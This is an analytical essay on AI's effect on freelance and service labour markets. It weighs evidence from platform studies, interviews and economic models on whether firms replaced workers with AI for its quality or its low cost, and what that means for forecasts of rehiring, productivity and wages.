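Studies of freelance platforms allow a better comparison because they follow different kinds of work. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who is AI replacing?* (2025) that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators came out. Their 2024 working paper reported falls of 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software, app and web development, and 10 percent for engineering.

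Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of work. With help from GPT-4o, they labeled 12 of these as substitutable, meaning that a non-expert could do the work with AI. Posts for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to work that AI didn't affect. Since posts for unaffected work grew by 17 percent, the actual decline was about 11 percent (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). The paper reports 7 percent because it subtracts 24 from 17.

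The table converts their estimates for different kinds of jobs into percentages.

| Substitutable jobs | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% (not significant) |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% (not significant) |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% (not significant) |
| Client wants a novice | −17% |
| Client wants intermediate experience | −24% |
| Client wants a veteran | −26% |

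Posts fell by 59 percent for "About Us" pages and by 20 percent for blog writing, but did not fall significantly for fiction or editing. Translation posts fell more for Western European languages than for less common ones such as Arabic and Hebrew, where AI was weaker. An AI subscription costs the same in every language, so this pattern suggests that clients cared about quality. Spanish is an exception, because its translation posts did not decline significantly. The pattern doesn't show that AI translated as well as a person, because clients may have switched when its French was only passable.

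The timing gives some reason to think the AI's work was worse. Clients were already posting fewer jobs in 2023, and GPT-4o, which came out the following year, won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons with experienced professionals in GDPval. But those tasks took professionals hours, and an "About Us" page is much easier to write.

ChatGPT's release also isn't a clean test of price or quality, because it made AI better, cheaper and easier to use at the same time. It also made clients aware of what AI could do. Demirci and colleagues found that when Google searches pairing ChatGPT with a kind of work rose by one standard deviation, posts for that work fell by 8 percent. AI very probably triggered the drop, but clients' awareness of AI may have mattered as much as what it could do.

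Later data are more mixed. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared Upwork posts with what people use ChatGPT for. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which ChatGPT users either did a lot of the work and it lost share on Upwork, or did little of it and it gained share. The other 20 went the opposite way, and about half of the 63 would fit by chance. Between early 2025 and early 2026, web development lost 2 points of share while mobile development gained 2.3, although AI can write code for both. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in finding that AI and freelancers can thrive together, but they call their results descriptive. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) had reported similar figures from Upwork, with AI replacing simple, repetitive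 work while demand for AI-related jobs grew.

### Whether the best freelancers kept their work

The best freelancers apparently lost work, which we wouldn't expect if AI only matched mediocre freelancers and clients refused to accept anything worse than they had before.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those offering writing services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. These effects look small beside the fall in posts, but the average freelancer starts a job only once every two or three months. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10 percent.

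The researchers measured freelancers' quality in several ways, including past earnings, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Scoring well on these measures didn't protect freelancers from losing work, and those with higher past earnings seem to have lost slightly more. Teutloff and colleagues likewise found that the number of job posts seeking experienced freelancers fell at least as much as the number seeking novices, though their estimates are too imprecise to show which fell more.

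This is some evidence of cost-driven substitution, since replacing veterans saves more money and AI is less likely to match their work.

But there are other explanations. Top freelancers may do different kinds of jobs, some of which AI does well. Weaker freelancers may also have improved by using AI. Raj, who studied how freelancers responded to AI, told Knowledge at Wharton that AI was letting lower-skilled workers compete with higher-skilled ones. In that case, a higher-skilled freelancer can lose a job to a cheaper one who uses AI, rather than to AI alone.

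Hui and colleagues can't separate a fall in demand from a change in the supply of freelancers, but other studies suggest that demand fell. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per substitutable post rose by about 22 percent, mostly because there were fewer posts. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that generative AI reduced the value of transactions by 31.5 percent, and that demand fell at once while freelancers left gradually.

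### What clients now pay for

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of them, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work; 13 were in both groups. One said freelancers he knew used to refuse to design a logo for less than $5, but now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut each other, and then design templates and AI. Another said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too."

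A client can say this without having tried AI, so the lower offer doesn't show that AI does the job well. Clients who still pay a person $2 for a logo may value that person's work more than AI's. If an AI logo would cost them 50 cents, including their own time, they must think the person's logo is worth at least $1.50 more. But 10 of the 11 designers Hasan interviewed used AI themselves, so some clients may be paying a person to operate it.

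Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices, and most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how clients negotiate than of how often they do so.

Platform data don't clearly show lower prices. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that clients' budgets for substitutable work fell by 12 percent, but the change isn't statistically significant, as the margin of error runs from a 23 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more. These findings are compatible with falling prices, since average pay rises when the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if nobody earns more for the same job.

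Some clients keep the AI's draft and pay a person to finish it. A developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI and then get stuck. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), which draws on an ongoing interview study, reports that clients hire freelancers to check and correct AI output for less than they used to pay for original work. These clients aren't satisfied with what AI produces on its own, but the lower pay doesn't show whether the corrected work is as good as what they used to buy.

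AI also leads clients to buy more freelance work. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were 52 percent higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers worked 41 percent more hours on these contracts, so the projects were probably larger.

### Setting the fall beside AI's ability

In October 2025, just after Stevens's data end, the best AI agent could match a freelancer on only 2.5 percent of the whole projects that Mazeika and colleagues tested. By then, the freelance share of spending among Ramp's customers had fallen by 79 percent. If AI had replaced freelancers on typical projects, nearly all of its work would have been worse than theirs.

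But clients don't choose at random which projects to give to AI. The test was mostly visual work, while the clearest losses on platforms were in writing and translation. The type of work explains the mismatch better than its length does. Teutloff and colleagues found that jobs of up to three weeks had declined most, and the median project in the test took a freelancer only 11.5 hours.

The decline in visual work is harder to explain. In their working paper, Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for 3D modeling fell by about 16 percent after image generators came out, even though those tools made flat pictures. Some clients may have settled for a picture. Others may have stopped ordering 3D work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the slump in crypto, which the researchers blame for the decline in blockchain jobs.

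### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients accepted worse work | Jobs disappear even where AI is worse, and top freelancers lose work too | Posts fell while models were weak, and veterans were not spared | Nobody compared the old work with the new |
| AI did the lost jobs well | Jobs disappear where AI is strongest, and harder ones remain | Routine writing fell most, and the remaining jobs are more complex | Clients may have switched as soon as AI was passable |
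| Employees did the work with AI | Staff spend time on tasks that freelancers used to do | ChatGPT users often do tasks from other occupations | Nobody measured how long they spent |
| Demand fell for other reasons | The fall starts before ChatGPT and includes work AI can't do | Some of the decline at Ramp's customers began early, and 3D modeling fell too | This doesn't explain why writing fell so much more than unaffected work |

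Causes other than AI probably explain a good part of the fall in Ramp's data, where the comparison between companies is weak. They are a much less convincing explanation for the declines in the platform studies. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts fell in every category they tracked, including data entry and video, but posts for writing fell much further. I think there is about a 90 percent chance that AI caused most of this extra decline in writing and translation.

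Employees must have done some of the work, because someone has to tell the AI what to write and decide whether to use the result. Chin and colleagues report that 43.5 percent of the work-related ChatGPT messages that OpenAI could match to an occupation's tasks involved an occupation other than the user's own. Teutloff and colleagues also found fewer posts for novices in work where AI helps experts but can't replace them, and suggest that clients' junior staff had taken over some of that work. Hasan cites an experiment in which professionals who wrote with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced work of 18 percent higher quality. An employee with ChatGPT could therefore plausibly match a cheap freelancer, even if ChatGPT alone could not.

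If employees took over the work, it may or may not have gotten worse. An employee might spend an hour making the AI's article as good as the freelancer's, or publish the first draft after two minutes.

There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the writing jobs AI displaced in 2023 were lost to its low cost rather than its quality. The models were weak but cost very little to use, and good freelancers lost work too. The main reason for doubt is that many of the displaced freelancers may have been no better than an employee with ChatGPT. For late 2025, the odds are closer to even, since the models had improved a lot and Stevens's data don't measure the quality of the work.

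Existing records from a few hundred companies could largely settle whether AI replaces freelance writers for its quality or its low cost. Each company would supply the last 20 articles it bought from freelancers and the first 20 it made with AI, along with the hours its staff spent on them. Editors could compare the articles without knowing which ones were made with AI, and website traffic would show whether readers responded differently. If the AI articles did worse and took only a few minutes of staff time, the companies were probably choosing AI for its low cost.

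## What the answer changes in a forecast

Whether firms replaced workers with AI for its quality or its low cost matters most for forecasts of productivity and rehiring. It matters less for forecasts of job losses over the next year or two, because firms will usually keep using AI either way unless costs change a lot.

### Two economies with the same job losses

Suppose AI has taken over the customer service jobs from the earlier example in two economies. In both, a person's reply is worth $6 and costs $4, while an AI reply costs $1. The AI reply is worth $6.50 in the capability-driven economy and $5 in the cost-driven one. In the cost-driven economy, the AI reply is worth $1 less than a person's only because AI makes two more serious errors per hundred replies than people do, and each error costs the firm $50. In the capability-driven economy, AI makes serious errors no more often than people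 do.

The table shows how much more the firm gains from an AI reply than from a person's. If the number is negative, the firm would do better with people.

| Change | Capability-driven economy | Cost-driven economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| A better model adds $1 to the value of an AI reply | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| AI's full cost doubles to $2 | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| AI's full cost rises to $3.50 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
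| The cost of a person's reply falls to $1.50 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| A serious error costs $160 instead of $50 | $3.50 | −$0.20 |

Firms in both economies keep AI if nothing changes, if the model improves, or if AI's cost doubles, so a forecast of these jobs would be the same for both. The other three changes give firms in the cost-driven economy a reason to rehire.

In this example, a large rise in AI's cost and a large fall in wages affect the firm equally, because each cuts its saving by $2.50. The effects on workers are very different, because if wages fell they would return for less than half their old pay. Firms can also pay lower wages by hiring abroad, so a firm in one country that switches back from AI to human workers may create jobs in another.

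If low wages delay automation, as Latif expects in online freelancing, a low-wage economy could lose few jobs now and many later, once AI becomes cheap enough or good enough to compete.

The effect of stricter liability depends on why AI's work is worth more than a person's. If its replies are valuable because they are instant, but they contain more errors, a high enough penalty for errors could make firms in the capability-driven economy rehire too. Other rules apply however good the AI is. Ravindran and colleagues cite statutory audits in India, which a person has to sign. Gartner (2026) predicts that rules giving customers a right to talk to a person will raise human-assisted service volume by 30 percent by 2028. Such rules could bring back jobs in both economies.

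### Productivity and wages

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $70. If its work is as good as a person's, the firm gains $30, or 30 percent of the original cost. If the work is worth $25 less, the firm gains only $5, or 5 percent.

If such tasks make up 5 percent of the economy's costs, the economy-wide gain is 1.5 percent without a quality gap (0.05 × 0.30) and 0.25 percent with one (0.05 × 0.05). In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, those gains are worth $450 billion and $75 billion. The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only the job losses and the cost saving could overestimate the gain sixfold.

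This calculation assumes that the firm bears the whole loss of quality. Suppose the loss is instead worth $35 for every $100 of work, but the firm bears only $5 of it because its customers can't easily leave. The firm gains $25 by using AI, while the economy as a whole loses $5.

Productivity gains help other workers because firms and customers have more real income to spend on other things. But displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes wages down. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of the economy's costs, AI takes over 5 of those 60 points, and everyone displaced finds other work. If each task keeps the same share of total spending, labor's share of income falls to 55 percent. Average wages fall by about 7 percent without a quality gap (55/60 × 1.015 = 0.930) and about 8 percent with one.

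This leaves out new kinds of work and extra investment, which could raise wages in both cases. It suggests when AI's savings are this modest, the quality gap affects average wages much less than the displacement does.

### What a rise in AI's price would do

If AI costs 3 percent as much as a worker, a fivefold price rise brings it to 15 percent, which still saves the firm 85 percent. But if AI's full cost is 60 percent of the worker's, with 15 points for the model and 45 for supervision, the same rise brings the model to 75 percent and the full cost to 120 percent, so the worker would be cheaper.

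The table shows how much the model's price would have to rise before the firm switched back. The last column assumes the AI's work is worth less than the worker's, by an amount equal to 25 percent of the worker's cost.

| AI's full cost, as a share of the worker's | After a fivefold rise in the model's price | Break-even rise, no quality gap | Break-even rise, with a quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
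| 3%, all for the model | 15% | 33-fold | 25-fold |
| 60%, with 15 for the model and 45 for supervision | 120% | 3.7-fold | 2-fold |

A forecaster needs to know both why a firm replaced workers with AI and what makes up the AI's full cost. If the firm did it to save money and the AI is very cheap, it could keep using the AI after almost any plausible price rise. A firm that chose AI for its capability could return to human workers if the AI needs expensive supervision to match them.

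Wages matter in a similar way, though lower wages also make supervision cheaper. In the 60 percent case, the worker's wage would have to fall by about 73 percent before a firm with no quality gap switched back. With the quality gap, a fall of about 27 percent would be enough, which is within the range of what firms have saved by moving work abroad.

Gartner expects a large rise in the price of AI for customer service because vendors will stop subsidizing it, data centers will cost more, and harder cases will use more computing. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, so the forecast is more plausible for firms that give AI harder work than for those that keep using it for simple tasks such as password resets.

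### How better models change the forecast

Cost-driven substitution can later become capability-driven. In the cost-driven economy, replacing the model with one that doesn't make the extra errors leaves employment unchanged, because the firm has already replaced its staff. But if AI's cost then rises to $3.50, the firm keeps AI, whereas with the older model it would have rehired.

Forecasts of rehiring that rely on today's quality gap between AI and human work can go out of date quickly. If AI keeps improving as fast as its scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest, then by the time AI prices rise, the gap will have closed at many firms that accepted worse work.

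But better models don't reduce the need for labor at a steady rate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, rerunning the AI until the result is right. AI can also do several steps in a row while the worker checks only the last one. This saves checking time, but if any step fails, the AI has to repeat the whole chain.

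In their two-step example, the hard step takes a worker 6 units of time to do by hand or 3.5 to check, and the easy step takes 8 to do by hand or 4 to check. AI's chance of success on the hard step is its chance on the easy step raised to the 11th power. The table applies their formulas to five levels of AI quality, counting each unit as one minute.

| AI success on easy step | AI success on hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's expected time |
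|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Almost 0% | Worker does both steps | 14.0 minutes |
| 70% | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 minutes |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 minutes |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 minutes |

Raising AI's success rate on the easy step from 70 to 90 percent saves 1.3 minutes of labor. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent saves 3 minutes, because at about 92 percent it becomes worthwhile to let AI do both steps. A forecaster who extended the trend from below 92 percent would underestimate the next fall in labor.

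In data on how people use Claude, Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI are next to each other in a workflow more often than chance would produce. This supports the theory's idea of chains, but it doesn't show that firms' need for labor drops suddenly as models improve.

The worker in this model keeps trying until the result is acceptable, so there is no quality gap. A firm willing to accept some failed work could hand both steps to AI before it reached the threshold. This is one way cost-driven substitution could come first.

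The speed of improvement also affects total employment. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, because firms need time to expand. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Their model has no quality gap either, so forecasts can differ widely even when they assume the same motive for replacing workers.

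### Work where errors are expensive

A forecaster who sees AI take over one kind of work may overestimate what it can do elsewhere, especially if firms adopted it to cut costs. Firms accept worse work most readily where mistakes are cheap. Suppose an AI makes two more serious errors per hundred tasks than people do. If each error in a customer reply costs $50, the extra errors cost $1 per reply, and a firm that saves $3 per reply still comes out ahead. If the same AI processed insurance claims and each error cost $5,000, the extra errors would cost $100 per claim. A firm that could save only $60 per claim would keep its staff.

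Reviewing the AI's work can change this result. If a $30 review catches nearly all the extra errors, the insurer still saves about $30 per claim by using AI, but it needs people to do the reviews. A forecast for such work should include both the AI's error rate and the cost of finding errors.

Capability-driven substitution is a better guide to other work if the AI is as accurate as people. Expensive errors are then an equal drawback for both, provided their errors are equally severe. If the firm values the AI mainly for speed, the AI's success with customer replies is weak evidence of how well it would handle claims. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labor, argues more broadly that even high-quality AI work may not replace people. Adoption also depends on cost, the rules a firm must follow and whether the output meets the needs of later stages of work.

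Stricter liability could also remove much of the benefit of long AI chains. In the two-step example, AI that succeeds at the easy step 95 percent of the time brings the worker's time down to 7.4 minutes. If the law required a person to check every AI step, the fastest arrangement would take the worker 10.2 minutes, with the hard step done by hand and AI doing only the easy one. The firm would lose nearly all the time it had saved as AI's success rate rose from 90 to 95 percent.

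### How one firm's choice affects others

A firm that saves money with AI may cut its prices, sell more and hire for other work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* includes this effect in a simulation of 300 human job seekers and 25 firms. AI systems apply for the same jobs as people, and firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. Wages are fixed. Without AI, the firms have about 250 positions in total.

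| AI's cost relative to the wage | Rise in unemployment, in percentage points | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 277 |

In the simulation, cheaper AI displaces fewer people because firms expand more, and some of the new positions go to people. How much demand responds to prices matters even more. With that response doubled, AI that costs 70 percent of the wage raises unemployment by only 0.7 percentage points.

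In the simulation, firms gain nothing from quality beyond "good enough". But a quality gap should have an effect similar to a higher AI cost, since both reduce what a firm gains by filling a position. An economy where AI replaces workers for its low cost could therefore have more unemployment than one where it replaces them for its quality, if the price of AI is the same in both.

The result for AI that costs as much as a worker is less convincing as a forecast. In the simulation, this AI gets jobs because it applies constantly, while people take time to find openings. A real firm might wait a few weeks for a suitable person, so a higher AI price would probably help workers more than the simulation implies.

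*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies how displaced workers' lost spending affects firms. Suppose a worker costs $100, AI costs $30, and workers spend half their income on what the industry sells. If a displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income, replacing that worker saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that automates bears only $5 of this loss, so its net gain is $65, while the industry's is $35.

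Each additional task is harder to automate in this model, so firms stop when the extra difficulty cancels the gain. Because each firm ignores most of the lost sales, the seven firms automate nearly twice as much as they would if they decided together. This ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. Lower wages reduce the incentive to automate, but firms that still automate do too much of it.

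Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this basic motive "purely cost-driven", but they assume that AI and people produce the same output, so there is no quality gap. They also consider AI that produces more per task than a person. This increases the excess automation, because each firm automates to win customers from its rivals and these attempts cancel out. Replacing workers because AI is more capable can therefore hurt firms' combined profits more than replacing them to cut costs, even though customers get more for their money. By the same logic, if AI did worse work than people, firms whose customers could leave for a rival would automate less, though the paper doesn't cover that case.

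*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI but choose whether to keep a full team. In the model, a full team does better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales before payroll. Team members also spend part of their wages at other local firms, while AI fees leave the region.

These numbers illustrate the model. A firm's payroll is $100,000 with a full team and $50,000 with automation. Before payroll, the firm keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 50 cents with automation. Workers spend half their wages on local services.

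| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $220,000 | $65,000 | $60,000 |
| Automate | $195,000 | $46,250 | $47,500 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. All of them earn more if everyone keeps a team, but once everyone has automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses $1,250. Firms that replaced workers with AI to cut costs may therefore stay automated even when they would prefer to rehire together. This weakens the case for forecasting that low quality will automatically lead to rehiring.

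Better AI can also push a region from keeping teams to automating, even when keeping teams would still be more profitable for everyone. Capability-driven substitution in one industry can cause cost-driven substitution in another, because the workers it displaces spend less locally. Both effects should be weaker where firms sell mostly outside the region, or where displaced workers soon find jobs and keep spending locally. Banerjee and Wang don't estimate how common these conditions are.

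### What published forecasts assume

The main consultancy forecasts don't state how large a quality gap they assume, but readers can infer something about it from the reasons given. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* predicts the loss of 10.4 million jobs and calls jobs lost to AI "structural and permanent". Losses could be permanent because AI does the work better than people, but also because it stays very cheap.

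Forrester now attributes half of these losses to generative AI, up from 29 percent in its earlier forecast. Channel Dive reports that Forrester raised its estimate of jobs lost to generative AI by 2030 from 2.4 million to 5.17 million, and pointed to more accurate AI applications. This suggests that better AI triggers the losses, but it may still be less accurate than people.

Forrester says in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* that labor productivity would have to accelerate significantly for AI to replace people at scale. That is a reasonable test if AI replaces workers because of its capability, but a poor one if it replaces them because of its low cost. Replacement to cut costs could displace just as many people while adding little to productivity once statisticians account for worse quality.

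Forrester's *Predictions 2026* predicts reversals of AI layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages, which fits a cost motive. These reversals are compatible with permanent job losses only if those losses exclude many of the layoffs that firms blame on AI.

In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 firms would rehire 30 percent of the employees they had replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. It attributes this to firms struggling to match staffing decisions to their changing needs. Like other evidence from reversals, the forecast provides little evidence of why firms adopted AI.

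Forecasters could make their assumptions clearer by giving a probability for each motive and for each change that would lead firms to give up AI. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will replace a million workers, 40 percent of them to save money. The forecaster also sees a 25 percent chance that the price of AI will rise enough to make firms give it up in all of those cases but in none of the others. If all of those firms then rehired, the expected number of returning jobs would be 100,000. A reader who thought half of the firms would find it too expensive to rebuild their workforce could lower this to 50,000.
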